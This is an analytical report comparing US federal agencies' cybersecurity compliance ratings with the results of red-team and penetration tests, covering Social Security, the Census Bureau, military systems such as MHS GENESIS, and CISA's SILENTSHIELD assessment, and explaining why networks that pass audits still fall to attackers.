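The Record's *Census Bureau disputes Inspector General claim that hacking team gained unauthorized access* reported that the inspector general concluded the bureau was not effectively protected against a simulated real-world attack, and that the hacking team had been able to reach personal information. The bureau objected to the claim of unauthorized access because it had knowingly let the team into its systems.

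This is close to Klopp's defence at Social Security, and it has the same limits. The bureau was right that the exercise did not show an outsider breaking in, and a headline that omits this is misleading. But permission to enter a network does not include permission to use an administrator's account, and the useful result of an assumed-breach test is what happens between entry and administrator access. The bureau's explanation also doesn't account for its defenders missing the takeover. That failure would mean little if the bureau had told them to ignore the team's activity, but a good deal if only a few officials knew about the exercise, as is usual in red-team testing.

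The Commerce Department had trouble with detection elsewhere too. In *Fundamental Deficiencies in OS’ Cybersecurity Incident Response Program*, the department's inspector general found that security tools at its headquarters, the Office of the Secretary, were not properly configured to detect incidents. The office's security staff also did not effectively handle a simulated incident. The simulation tested how staff responded, so it doesn't count as a penetration, but these findings make it less likely that the Census Bureau's failure to detect a takeover was a fluke of one exercise.

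The Census Bureau result shows a gap between rating and test only if the Commerce Department was rated "effective" for the same period. Fiscal year 2022 is the better match, since six of the exercise's eight months fell in it and two in 2021. GAO counted 15 of the 23 large civilian agencies as not effective that year, so on those numbers alone, the odds are roughly two to one that Commerce was rated not effective, which would agree with the test. The department's 87 percent compliance score for fiscal year 2013 can't replace that rating. It predates the exercise by eight years, and OMB calculated it by a modified method because the inspector general had reviewed only a limited number of attributes.

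Even with an "effective" rating, this would be a weaker case than Social Security. The rating would cover all of the department's many bureaus, and that year's sample might have included few of the systems the red team attacked.

### How many gaps are there?

The confirmed gaps between civilian agencies' ratings and their red-team results all come from Social Security. Grant Thornton tested the same network each year from 2011 to 2013 and took it over all three times, and the agency had only partly fixed the underlying problems. The three takeovers are therefore better treated as one strong case than as three separate ones. Social Security was one of six large agencies that scored above 90 percent for fiscal year 2013, and we can't infer from its results how the other five would have fared against Grant Thornton.

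These gaps also all date from the period of compliance scores, so they don't establish that a test team has broken into an agency whose program is rated "effective" on the current maturity scale. CISA did not name the federal agency whose network its SILENTSHIELD red team took over, so the public cannot look up that agency's rating. At Interior, Health and Human Services or any other large department, a successful penetration test is more likely to confirm a "not effective" rating than to contradict an "effective" one.

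The table separates attacks from outside and inside where testers tried both. "Significant deficiency" means the finding under FISMA.

| Test | Result | Did defenders notice? | Rating in the same year | Gap or agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security, fiscal 2011, from inside | Testers controlled the Windows network | No | "Generally consistent" with FISMA, no significant deficiency | Gap |
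| Social Security, fiscal 2012, from inside | Testers controlled the Windows network and obtained personal records | No | Score of 98, significant deficiency | Gap with the score, agreement with the audit |
| Social Security, fiscal 2013, from inside | Testers controlled two servers and the Windows domain, and reached the mainframe | No | Score of 96, significant deficiency | Gap with the score, agreement with the audit |
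| Social Security, August 2015, from outside | Testers failed to get in | Unknown | Score of 84, significant deficiency | The agency passed, in agreement with the score |
| Social Security, August 2015, from inside | Testers took control and copied personal information, according to members of Congress | Probably not | Score of 84, significant deficiency | Weak gap with the score, agreement with the audit |
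| Census Bureau, 2021–22, from outside | Testers failed to get in | Unknown | No matched Commerce verdict | The bureau passed, but the comparison is open |
| Census Bureau, 2021–22, from inside | Testers took over a domain administrator account and reached personal information | No | No matched Commerce verdict | Open |

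## Did military systems approved to operate survive realistic attack?

Military systems and networks often failed to keep out test teams of moderate skill, even though most of them met the Pentagon's main security requirements. They did better against beginners. The published test results rarely mention authorizations, so it is harder to establish whether a particular system had a valid one when testers broke in. The best-documented case is MHS GENESIS, the military's electronic health record system. It failed an adversarial test in September 2018, and a senior official renewed its authorization within three months.

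The military has a longer series of test results than the civilian agencies, partly because its commanders have less choice about being tested. Social Security chose to invite Homeland Security's testers in. But in fiscal year 2003, Congress told the Pentagon's test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), to assess the networks of the armed services and the combatant commands every year, according to DOT&E's fiscal year 2016 report. Combatant commands are the headquarters that run operations in a region, such as the Pacific, or for a function, such as transport.

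### How the Pentagon approves, inspects and attacks its systems

Until 2014, the Defense Department approved military systems through its own certification and accreditation process, which required a long series of controls on networks and information systems. It then adopted NIST's Risk Management Framework. GAO described the two processes as similar in an October 2018 review of weapon systems. The bigger change was that the new process applied more widely to weapons. The department had written cybersecurity policies for decades but had only recently begun applying them to aircraft, ships and missiles.

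The department used Command Cyber Readiness Inspections to judge a whole base or headquarters instead of a single system. Inspectors visited a site, scanned its computers for missing patches, compared their settings with the department's technical standards, and gave the site a grade. Like the civilian ratings, the grade mostly reflected whether safeguards were in place, and the inspectors did not try to take over the network.

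The test office's red teams do try. For new systems, DOT&E set out a two-step method in August 2014:

1. **Cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment.** Testers look for flaws together with the program's manager, and the program then gets a chance to fix them.
2. **Adversarial assessment.** A red team attacks while a military unit equipped with the system tries to carry out its mission.

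The owners see a list of their system's weaknesses before the second step, so if the red team gets in through one of them, the owners had already been warned about it. The office also sends red teams against live networks, mostly during military exercises.

### Compliance rose, and red teams still got in

In fiscal year 2014, overall compliance with the relevant security standards exceeded 85 percent on the networks that DOT&E assessed, and compliance had risen since the previous year in all but two areas. Military units were installing more of their patches on time. Red teams reported that some beginner and intermediate techniques worked less often than before, and DOT&E attributed this to the better patching.

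The same red teams still got into their target networks, mainly through vulnerable web services and phishing, then spread using stolen passwords and other login details. DOT&E judged at least one military mission to be at high risk from the attacks in every exercise it assessed. It thought determined attackers could probably gain a foothold in most of the Defense Department's networks.

That last statement is a judgement about what real attackers could do, not a count of networks that testers entered, and it describes a foothold, which is less than control. Quoting it alone also makes compliance look useless, which isn't what DOT&E found.

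The two areas where compliance had not improved were security design and configuration, and identification and authentication, which largely means passwords. The red teams also used passwords to spread. DOT&E found numerous violations of the department's password rules and suggested that the rules were too hard to follow, too hard to enforce, or both. The detailed compliance results therefore pointed to a weakness that the attackers exploited, but this weakness was not visible in the overall compliance figure of more than 85 percent.

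DOT&E concluded that a dedicated attacker would probably get in unless compliance came close to 100 percent. This is plausible because one weak administrator password can be enough to let an attacker in, but DOT&E did not publish a comparison of break-ins at different levels of compliance. Its best example of a successful defence depended on more than compliance. During the Turbo Challenge 14 exercise, defenders at Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, stopped a red team of intermediate skill from affecting the command's missions. DOT&E called this one of the few times a combatant command had quickly detected such an attack and responded well enough to defeat it.

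DOT&E credited skilled local defenders and security-conscious users and administrators, who enforced strong passwords, hardened outward-facing servers, used automated scripts to review network logs consistently, and reported and handled incidents effectively. These are ordinary practices that an auditor could put on a checklist, but Transportation Command's staff carried them out well enough during the attack to stop it.

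In more than half of that year's assessments, local staff detected intrusions and began to respond. But they were often too slow to stop an intermediate or advanced attacker from moving to another machine or gaining more privileges. Some responded by rebooting or reloading the affected systems, which cut off users in the middle of a mission and could remove installed patches.

### The results depended on the attacker

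Two years later, most of the systems and networks DOT&E had assessed met key compliance criteria, but red teams continued to compromise the department's systems. DOT&E wrote that "mere compliance with cybersecurity controls is not enough". It did not publish how many of the compliant systems the red teams compromised. The teams succeeded so routinely that they very likely compromised some of them, but these findings don't provide a success rate against compliant systems.

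The department sorts attackers into four tiers. The table combines GAO's descriptions of the tiers with the results DOT&E reported for fiscal year 2016.

| Tier | What the attacker can do | How the military fared |
|---|---|---|
| Nascent | Has little or no organised capability and only public information about the target | Outer defences had improved significantly |
| Limited | Uses public tools against networks that are easy to reach | Networks with current patches and correct settings could usually hold out |
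| Moderate | Uses customised malicious software and can reach more isolated networks | Red teams routinely got in and operated undetected for long periods |
| Advanced | Runs long campaigns that draw on several sources of intelligence | Critical missions remained at risk in major exercises |

The boundary between the second and third rows is not sharp. DOT&E wrote that teams imitating a moderate attacker "or below" routinely got in and went unnoticed, so teams imitating limited attackers must also have gotten into some networks. Those networks most likely had missing patches or bad settings.

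The results against the limited tier of attackers are the most encouraging for compliance. DOT&E reported that some programs and networks had recently shown effective defences against these attackers for the first time. It credited faster patching and better password protection, both of which auditors check. Checklists appear to have raised the skill an attacker needed, but not to the level of the attackers the military worries about most.

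### What testers did to weapons

Test officials told GAO that before about 2014, many people in the department did not believe cybersecurity applied to weapon systems. Program offices tried to avoid cyber tests by arguing that their weapons had no cybersecurity requirements.

GAO read test reports from 2012 to 2017 and found that testers had routinely discovered mission-critical flaws in nearly all the weapon systems under development. It described individual tests without naming the weapons:

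- Two testers needed one hour to get into a weapon system and one day to gain full control of it.
- One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.
- Another took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens in real time.
- A team made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to keep operating.
- One team downloaded 100 gigabytes of data.
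- In one case, testers had to stop for safety reasons after merely scanning the system, which is one of the first things most attackers would do.

Several programs had installed commercial or open-source software without changing its default password, so testers could look the password up on the internet.

Defenders often failed to notice the test teams. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went undetected even though it deliberately made its activity conspicuous. A third team rebooted a system to simulate a denial-of-service attack, but the operators did not suspect one because unexplained crashes were normal for that system. In another test, the intrusion detection system correctly identified the testers' activity, but operators had come to ignore its warning light because it was always red. An auditor could have accurately recorded that the weapon had a working intrusion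 detection system.

Many program officials, including some whose systems had never had a cyber test, still told GAO that their systems were secure because of the controls they had applied. Officials at one defence agency could not point to any test results and instead gave a list of controls. But such a list is weak evidence of security. One system in the test reports had role-based access control, which limits each user to the functions needed for their job, but its internal communications were unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password and log in as the administrator.

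Some of the flaws were already known but had not been fixed. In one test, the program had corrected only 1 of 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same vulnerabilities to take control of the system. Program officials said they had found a solution but that it had not been implemented because of contractor error.

GAO's findings are evidence that officials who trusted a list of controls were often wrong about what an attacker could do. The findings don't show that approved systems failed realistic tests, because most of the weapons were still in development and may not yet have had permission to operate.

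### Were the tests unrealistic?

Some officials whose programs had failed tests questioned the results. Officials in one program complained that testers had more information and access than an adversary would have. Officials in another objected that testers had asked for details of the system's design, which in effect made the program office point out its own weak spots. Test organisations and the National Security Agency (NSA) dismissed these complaints when GAO raised them. They said that real attackers do not face the testers' limits on time and money, and that the extra help lets a short test imitate a moderate or advanced attacker.

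The officials' complaint is partly valid on speed. A design document can save testers weeks of exploration, so a takeover in one day doesn't mean that a foreign intelligence service starting from nothing would need only one day. One test official told GAO that the time it takes to break a password is not a useful measure of security, because a determined attacker could spend months or years trying. That is a fair reason not to read much into the nine-second password, but it also weakens the officials' complaint, because a head start of a few weeks matters little if attackers have months.

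Testers' inside knowledge of a system's design also can't explain the worst failures. Anyone can look up a default password online without it, and it didn't cause operators to leave their logs unread or ignore a warning that was always on.

Most of the artificial limits made the tests easier for the defenders. Tests usually lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with its target. Testers generally left out specialized components such as industrial control systems, which run equipment such as ship engines. In one case they could not attack the contractor's corporate network, although the weapon system relied on it, and in another they could not use classified networks. They mostly imitated attackers with nascent to moderate capabilities.

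The objection is more convincing when it concerns where the attack starts. GAO mentions one weapon that satisfactorily kept out remote users, but not insiders or "near-siders", people with physical access to a system but no permission to use it, such as visitors touring a ship. If the weapon is normally behind guards and fences, its program office can reasonably say that a remote attacker would have failed. But that shows only that the weapon resisted remote attack, not that it is secure. Outsiders also have more ways in than some officials realised. Several told GAO that their weapons were safer because they had no direct internet connection, but weapons can receive data through radios, radar, and removable drives.

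On balance, the complaint is a reason to publish what help testers received and to be careful with figures like "one hour", but not a good reason to prefer the list of controls to the test results.

### MHS GENESIS

MHS GENESIS is the clearest case of a named system that was authorized to operate but failed to withstand a realistic attack. The military planned to use it for the medical records of 9.4 million people. It consists mainly of commercial software and runs in a commercial data centre. Staff began using it at Fairchild Air Force Base in February 2017, and at three other sites in Washington State by October.

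In its report for fiscal year 2016, DOT&E scheduled the adversarial assessment for July and August 2017, but it took place in September 2018, when the system had been in use for 19 months.

The department's chief information officer began scans in January 2017, and 313 vulnerabilities in the most severe category were still open that October. Exploiting one of these vulnerabilities lets an attacker directly expose, alter or cut off data. *DOD Healthcare Management System Modernization (DHMSM)*, DOT&E's account of the program for fiscal year 2017, concluded from these flaws that the system was not survivable in contested cyberspace. DOT&E calls a system survivable if it keeps its critical functions while under attack. The program manager had not fixed or mitigated the severe flaws before the first site went live.

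In September 2018, a Navy red team and the Joint Interoperability Test Command, which tests the Defense Department's information systems, attacked MHS Genesis as an insider, a near-sider and an outsider, and all three attacks succeeded. DOT&E again found the system "not survivable in a cyber-contested environment". The result was worse than those at Social Security in 2015 and the Census Bureau, where attacks from outside had failed. FCW's *Red team hackers crack MHS Genesis* (2019) reported the finding from the unclassified summary. The detailed results are classified, so the public record doesn't show whether the testers reached patient records or how quickly defenders noticed.

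Stacy Cummings, who had led the program, told a Senate subcommittee in written testimony in April 2019 that the department's chief information officer had renewed the system's "Authority to Operate with Conditions" for 12 months on November 29, 2018. "Renewed" implies that the system already had an authorization, and hospitals were using it every day. But Cummings (2019) did not give the date of the earlier approval, so we can't confirm that it was in force during the September attack.

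The next test was a cooperative assessment at the data centre from July 29 to August 9, 2019, well within the 12-month authorization. DOT&E reported that 11 of 20 known vulnerabilities remained and that the testers had found 7 new ones. It judged the vendor's progress insufficient to protect patient records. The assessment shows that a currently authorized system still had more than half of its known weaknesses. It doesn't show another takeover, because the testers were searching for flaws with the owners' help.

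MHS GENESIS counts as a gap because the approval and the successful attacks came less than three months apart, but the chief information officer who renewed the authorization was not misled by the paperwork. He appears to have known that the risk was serious and accepted it. His own scans had found hundreds of severe flaws a year earlier, and he renewed the authorization after the red team's attacks. He attached conditions to the renewal, and an independent check he had ordered began the same day. The program started a cybersecurity "get-well plan" in December.

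That decision is open to criticism, but an official choosing between an insecure new system and possibly worse old ones could reasonably keep the new one running. The new system was to replace hundreds of separate installations of older software, and Cummings argued that it improved on them, for example by requiring users to log in with a smartcard. Cummings also wrote that the department had brought nearly 90 percent of the identified risk down to moderate or lower, which left about a tenth above moderate.

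Expanding the system before the repairs were done is harder to defend. In December 2018 the department approved installation at further sites, and four of them began using the system in September 2019, a month after testers had confirmed that 11 old flaws remained. Testers attacked it again from August 17 to September 1, 2020, according to DOT&E. Government Executive's *The Defense Health Record System Still Faces Cyber and Training Issues* (2022) reported that the verdict in January 2022 was still "not yet survivable", despite some improvements. The military finished installing the system at all its major treatment facilities in March 2024.

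For other systems, it is harder to match approvals with test results. For fiscal year 2016 alone, DOT&E listed about 40 cybersecurity tests of systems that included the MQ-9 Reaper drone, the Littoral Combat Ship and several parts of the F-35 fighter. DOT&E also reported that most operational tests had found significant vulnerabilities, but the list doesn't give results or authorizations for individual systems. Many of them probably had some kind of approval, since officials don't normally let military systems connect to networks without one. But that isn't enough to show that any particular system was approved and still failed a realistic attack, as MHS GENESIS did.

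### How the department changed its yardstick

The Pentagon has since rewritten both its inspections and its approval process. On March 1, 2024, the headquarters responsible for defending the department's networks replaced Command Cyber Readiness Inspections with Cyber Operational Readiness Assessments. The older inspections checked a site against a very broad set of requirements. Assessors now concentrate on the weaknesses that known attackers are most likely to use and on the boundary between a site's network and the outside world.

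This should make the grade more informative, because a site can no longer make up for an exposed server as easily by doing well on dozens of minor requirements. But the assessor checks for weaknesses that attackers often use without actually attacking the site, so the grade doesn't directly show whether the site's defenders would notice an intruder.

In September 2025, the department announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace the Risk Management Framework, which it criticised for relying too much on static checklists and manual work. The construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboarding and operations. The department promised more automation, constant monitoring, and approvals that staff keep up to date instead of renewing every few years.

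NIST had meant the framework itself to fix the problem of static paperwork. The new construct may do better, particularly if officials act on test results before they approve a system, but it's not clear from its published principles whether it will. MHS GENESIS already had scans, repeated testing and an informed official, yet it kept operating with known flaws.

The latest FISMA document from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name) Office of Inspector General doesn't provide a public rating, which makes it harder to compare the military with civilian agencies. *The DoW's FY 2025 Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026), published on July 16, 2026, contains recommendations about compliance. The inspector general cautions that its results do not fully represent the requirements for each metric or the department's overall rating, so they can't serve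 as a score to compare with a red-team result.

### Have the test results improved?

Military systems improved in some respects between 2009 and 2016. DOT&E found that defences at the edges of networks had become significantly better and that some networks could now stop limited attackers. It also saw good results when its staff found a weakness, helped the command fix it, and then checked the fix. At Pacific Command and Northern Command, red teams that operated over long periods found serious vulnerabilities that more than a decade of short exercises had missed, and the commands quickly addressed them.

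Year-to-year comparisons are less reliable than they look, because the tests changed too. Commanders gradually allowed more realistic attacks, so a network could become safer and still do no better against the red team. Many of the most expert testers also left for private companies, which would have made some tests easier to pass. DOT&E did not publish figures that would separate these effects from real changes in security.

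In 2018, GAO thought it was too early to tell whether the reforms of the previous four years had worked for weapons. Some of the new requirements applied mainly to new programs, which would take many years to reach operational testing. Older weapons would stay in service in the meantime, and newer ones would often have to connect to them.

The public evidence has also become thinner. Government Executive reported that DOT&E's January 2022 report was the first to have a version that left out "controlled unclassified information", a label for material that is sensitive but not secret. Later public accounts can be sparse. For example, DOT&E has recorded that MHS GENESIS went through multiple rounds of operational and cyber testing between 2019 and 2023, and that the program has committed to at least one more operational test to cover outstanding requirements. Without the test results, readers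 can't tell whether a red team could still get in.

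## Why can a network pass its audits and still fall to an attacker?

Auditors examine a sample of an organisation's systems and mostly check whether the required safeguards are in place. An attacker needs only one route that works. A network can therefore do well in an audit while several such routes stay open.

The most detailed public example from a civilian agency is a test that CISA ran in 2023 under the name SILENTSHIELD. Its red team attacked a large agency without notice, imitating hackers who work for a foreign government, and then spent three months helping the agency's staff improve their defences. Because the unnamed agency's rating is unknown, the test doesn't count as a gap between ratings and red-team results, but it does show how a series of ordinary safeguards can fail. How each safeguard might have looked in an audit can only be inferred, because CISA did not report what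 the agency's auditors had concluded about them.

### How the attack went

The team first got in through a public web server with a known flaw in its Oracle software. The agency had gone three months without installing the patch. The relevant safeguard is flaw remediation, which means finding missing patches and installing them. An agency can show an auditor a written patching policy, a scanner and an up-to-date list of overdue patches while an exposed server stays on that list. The team promptly told its contacts at the agency about the server, but the agency took more than two weeks to patch it.

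The server was one of a group of Solaris machines, separate from the agency's Windows network. In old backup files that any user could read, the team found the scrambled password of an administrator account and cracked it with a list of common passwords. The password had expired, so the system prompted the team to set a new one. The agency's vulnerability scanner regularly logged in to each machine with a powerful account. The team exploited a mistake in how the scanner ran commands to capture that account's password, which gave it access to the whole Solaris group. Password expiry and vulnerability scanning are both standard safeguards, and an auditor would probably have found both in operation.

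The team could not move directly from the Solaris machines to the Windows network because it had no Windows passwords, so it phished employees who dealt with the public. One of them opened a malicious file that gave the team control of a workstation. Agencies defend against phishing with staff training and with endpoint detection software, which watches each computer for suspicious behaviour. Training records can show that every employee finished the course, but the team needed only one employee to make a mistake. The endpoint software quarantined several of the team's tools, including the phishing file, but staff did not always look at its alerts.

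From that workstation, the team searched the agency's file servers and found a list of passwords that a former employee had left in an open folder. One of the listed accounts was a domain administrator in the parent domain, and another could administer most of the servers. Nobody had changed either password in more than eight years. The agency had an identity management system to control how people used such accounts, and it blocked some common ways of reusing stolen logins, but nobody had enrolled these two accounts in it. An auditor who sampled accounts from that system's records would have seen only the accounts it protected.

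The agency also tried to keep different kinds of administrators on separate machines, but server and domain administrators sometimes shared one. When a domain administrator logged in to a shared machine, the team took over the session and used it to copy the login details of everyone in the Windows domain.

The domain had trust relationships with the domains of other federal organisations, which let users of one reach some resources on another. The team cracked a weak password at one partner and used that account to find a second partner, where it cracked the password of a more powerful account and moved onto a machine. Tighter limits on these connections, or stronger passwords at the partners, would probably have prevented this. Each organisation could have documented and approved its own end of a connection without anyone testing the route through all three.

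About five months into the assessment, the team told the agency's security operations centre, the staff who watch for intrusions, what it had been doing. Until then, the centre did not appear to be investigating. Log review and incident response should have caught the team much earlier, and the agency had people and tools for both. A bug in the team's software produced 8 gigabytes of network traffic in an afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag it. Some system administrators spent weeks looking into odd behaviour on the Solaris machines, but the security centre did not know about it. The team watched the administrators work and reinstalled its software elsewhere.

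### Having a safeguard and having it work

Auditors can fairly easily confirm that a safeguard exists by looking at a policy, a licence or a page of settings, but that doesn't show that it works. In the SILENTSHIELD test, safeguards often didn't. Staff discovered that several firewalls around the Solaris machines were misconfigured or had been switched off by accident. A Windows logging tool was running, but any user could read its rules, so the red team could see where to put files without setting off an alert. Social Security's auditors likewise answered yes to a question about monitoring coverage in the year of their third undetected takeover.

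An auditor can find a switched-off firewall without a red team by sending a test connection through it, much as the EPA's auditors tested an email filter with four messages. Part of the difference between ratings and attack results therefore comes from how auditors work, and more hands-on audits would reduce it.

### Sampling and the weakest system

Federal evaluators test a sample of systems, which is a sensible way to estimate average security, but an attacker looks for the least secure system.

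Suppose an organisation has 500 systems, and each independently has a 99 percent chance of being secure. The chance that all of them are secure is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 percent, so the chance that at least one is insecure is about 99.3 percent. The table gives the latter figure for other numbers of systems and standards of security.

| Chance that each system is sound | 20 systems | 100 systems | 500 systems |
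|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 18% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 10% | 39% |
| 99.99% | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |

On average, 5 of the 500 systems in the first example would be unsound. If exactly 5 are, an auditor who picks 10 systems at random has about a 90 percent chance of missing all of them. The auditor could then accurately report that every system in the sample was sound, but the attacker would still have five places to start.

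The calculation assumes that systems fail independently, but real systems share administrators, settings and passwords, so they tend to fail together. In the extreme case, all 500 are copies of one template that has a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw. There is then only a 1 percent chance that any system is unsound, but if one is, all 500 are. Most networks are somewhere in between. If each system is 99 percent likely to be sound, the chance that at least one is unsound is therefore probably lower than 99.3 percent, but a single flaw may do much more damage than the calculation suggests. The Solaris machines had mostly the same local accounts, so one cracked password worked on many of them, though not on those where someone had changed it.

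Even if a network has an unsound system, an attacker still has to find it, reach it and get from there to something valuable, and the defenders may notice on the way. If the defenders had an even chance of stopping the attacker at each of five steps, the attacker would get through only about 3 percent of the time. But this calculation also assumes independence, which here overstates the defenders' chances. The same staff watch all five steps, and if they don't read their alerts, they are likely to miss the attacker at every step.

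### Routes that cross boundaries

Officials authorize each system within a defined boundary, but an attacker can move from one system to another. CISA noted that regular assessments and audits rarely cover routes between organizations, because of who owns the networks, what legal agreements allow and how little vendors disclose.

Attackers can also cross boundaries between networks within a single organisation. CISA (2023) described a three-month red-team test in 2022 of a large critical infrastructure operator, which kept its most sensitive systems on separate, strongly protected networks. The red team instead took control of the software that managed employees' computers, and could then take over workstations that connected to the sensitive systems. An assessor who looked only at the sensitive systems would have seen strong protections and might have missed this route.

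Sometimes the rules cover too little of the network. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the payment card industry's security standard applied only to the part of a network that held card data. A company could pass its audit by securing that part and leaving the rest unprotected. The researchers learned that the next version of the standard would cover the whole network. Their study did not cover FISMA, but a federal authorization with too narrow a boundary could have the same problem.

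### Evidence that goes out of date

An audit describes a network as it was when the auditors looked. According to CISA, real attackers broke into a large civilian agency in 2024 through a server that ran mapping software, using a flaw disclosed 11 days earlier. A yearly evaluation is very unlikely to catch a flaw that new.

A security check can itself create a weakness. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes another red-team test, in which the team entered a critical-infrastructure organisation through a web shell, a small program for controlling a server remotely. Outside assessors had apparently left it there after an earlier security assessment.

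An assessor for the payment card industry told Stevens and colleagues that companies often put off security repairs, then assign one or two people to them full-time for the 30 to 40 days before an audit. Auditors certified the retailer Target as compliant with the industry's security standard in September 2013, and it suffered a major data breach that November.

Out-of-date evidence explains less than one might expect. The two administrator passwords in the SILENTSHIELD test were more than eight years old. One site of the operator tested in 2022 had gone over a decade without changing the password for the account that signs logins to the Windows domain. Those weaknesses would have been present during any audit in that time.

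### Alarms that nobody practises answering

The agency that attackers entered in 2024 would have passed an audit that checked only whether it had an incident response plan, but it had not tested its plan for a long time. Staff missed an alert from the first server on July 15, four days after the break-in, and did not discover the attack until July 31. The plan also had no procedure for letting outsiders use the agency's security tools, which slowed the investigation when staff asked CISA for help.

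At the operator tested in 2022, the red team finished with 13 conspicuous actions to test the defenders' response. Ten got no reaction, including creating a new domain administrator account and transferring a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network. Staff interrupted one of the other three and isolated the computer involved. Antivirus software removed a malicious file in another, and four employees reported the third, a simulated ransomware attack.

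Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated*, reported that in two more recent tests, CISA's red team used phishing to get into workstations at a water utility and a government organisation. The utility's staff quarantined its three compromised workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. At the government organisation, the team reached sensitive systems. It also read the security staff's email and saw alerts about its own activity arriving with no response. The staff had missed them among thousands of false alarms.

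The red team used nearly identical methods in both tests and eventually gained full control in both, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). But the utility's defenders caught the team, which could continue only because its contacts there gave it fresh access. The defenders then caught it again at the edge of the network that runs the equipment. Both organisations had endpoint alerts and a security operations centre, so they would probably have received the same mark on a checklist that covered either.

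Practice helps defenders only if the attack methods vary. The defenders in the SILENTSHIELD test were used to catching their own organisation's red teams, whose methods they knew. CISA's team used different methods and got past nearly all of the defenders' detection rules.

### Working towards the score

Agencies have limited staff, and managers have good reason to assign them to whatever counts towards the score, especially when averaging lets a small gain in one area offset a serious failure in another. New York City's cyber command told Stevens and colleagues that its compliance team and several technicians had spent about four months preparing for an audit of how it protected federal tax data. Some of that work may have fixed real weaknesses, but it left the staff less time to look for weaknesses the audit would not cover.

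Rules can even give companies a reason to do less about security. The card standard required certain extra checks only if a company had wireless scanning or automated monitoring, so a company without these safeguards could not fail those checks. The researchers considered this a low risk, but an expert who had helped write the electricity grid's security rules gave a more worrying example. He said that the regulator fines companies even for violations they report themselves, so a company that searches hard for its own weaknesses may be fined for what it finds.

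FISMA ratings don't come with fines, so the incentive is probably weaker for federal agencies. But bad publicity can have a similar effect to fines, as the Social Security Administration found when Congress questioned it about a test the agency had invited.

### Was the standard broken or too weak?

When a network passes its audit but still falls to an attacker, either the organisation didn't actually meet the standard or the standard wasn't enough. The first problem calls for better auditing, such as hands-on tests, larger samples, and lists of accounts taken from the network itself rather than from the system that is supposed to manage them. The second requires a change to the standard, because better auditing would only confirm that the organisation complied.

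In most of the failures in the SILENTSHIELD test, the agency seems to have fallen short of federal standards, which already expect agencies to manage privileged accounts, review alerts and fix known flaws. It isn't always clear whether an agency missed a standard or the standard was too weak, because NIST lets agencies decide many of the details. For example, an agency could meet a patching deadline that it had set too leniently.

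The 2024 intrusion is a clearer case of a standard that was too weak. CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and a binding directive requires civilian agencies to fix them by set deadlines. The mapping software's flaw went on the list on July 15, four days after the attackers had used it to enter the first server. They used the same flaw to enter a second server on July 24, before the agency's deadline to patch it. The agency had other failings, but neither break-in depended on a missed deadline. CISA urges agencies to fix listed flaws immediately, but an auditor would have had to accept a patch made by the deadline.

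In other cases, an organisation knows about a weakness and decides not to fix it. In the test described in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, the red team found a vulnerability that the organisation's own security staff had already reported and its leaders had given a low priority. A stricter audit would have identified a problem the leaders already knew about.

### Problems in the standards themselves

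Stevens and colleagues studied how much insecurity remains when an organisation complies perfectly. They read three US standards line by line, assumed an organisation did exactly what each line required, and recorded anything that could still leave it insecure. All six researchers read the Internal Revenue Service's rules for agencies that hold federal tax data and discarded any issue they could not agree on. Smaller groups then read the payment card industry's standard and one of the electricity grid's standards.

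They found 148 issues and asked four experts who worked with the standards to judge 49 of them. An issue was "confirmed" if an expert had seen the problem or its consequences in practice, and "plausible" if the expert had not seen it but thought it could happen elsewhere.

| Standard | Controls | Issues found | Issues checked | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 (tax data) | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
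| PCI DSS (payment cards) | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| NERC CIP 007-6 (electricity grid) | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| **Total** | **1,239** | **148** | **49** | **36** | **10** | **3** |

Many of the issues were omissions. The tax rules did not require technicians to check that a backup was clean before restoring it after an attack, so they might restore the attacker's access along with the data. The electricity rules required companies to keep logs for 90 days, although some intruders stay hidden for years. The SILENTSHIELD agency kept some of its logs for only 60 to 90 days, which was too short to reconstruct a five-month intrusion from the beginning.

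A literal reading of the standards reflects how some auditors use them. All four experts had first-hand experience of auditors who treated the standards as a checklist, although NIST has insisted that its guidance was never meant to be one.

All but one of the 36 confirmed issues concerned the tax and card rules. The researchers read each document on its own, and the electricity expert thought that other parts of the grid's rules dealt with some of the problems they found. They also gave priority to serious issues when choosing what to show the experts, so the confirmation rate may not hold for the 99 they didn't show. The study is good evidence that full compliance can leave real weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often attackers get in through them, since an expert could confirm an issue that no attacker had ever used.

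The tax rules have a direct, though now old, link to federal security. Forty of their 81 issues came from a section that the IRS had copied from earlier versions of NIST's control catalogue, SP 800-53, which NIST has since revised.

One of the outdated requirements in that section was to make users change their passwords at fixed intervals, which encourages them to write the new ones down. CISA's red team saw a related problem in 2022. The operator's users apparently had to change their passwords every 60 days, and the team recorded one of them typing a new password that differed from the old one only in its last character. The user had followed the rule, but anyone who had stolen the old password could easily have guessed the new one.

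### Safeguards that stopped the testers

The same operator also provides good evidence that standard safeguards can work. CISA said it had a "mature cyber posture", though this was the testers' own judgement, not an official rating. The operator regularly commissioned penetration tests and paid to fix what they found. The red team examined more than three million of its internet addresses and found nothing easy to exploit, so it resorted to phishing. It sent tailored emails to seven employees and gained access through two of them.

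The team then took over the Windows domain, but could not crack any of the passwords it had copied from 610 service accounts, which slowed it down. It was targeting two sensitive systems. It tried to log in to one with passwords collected from an employee's workstation, but a multifactor authentication prompt stopped it.

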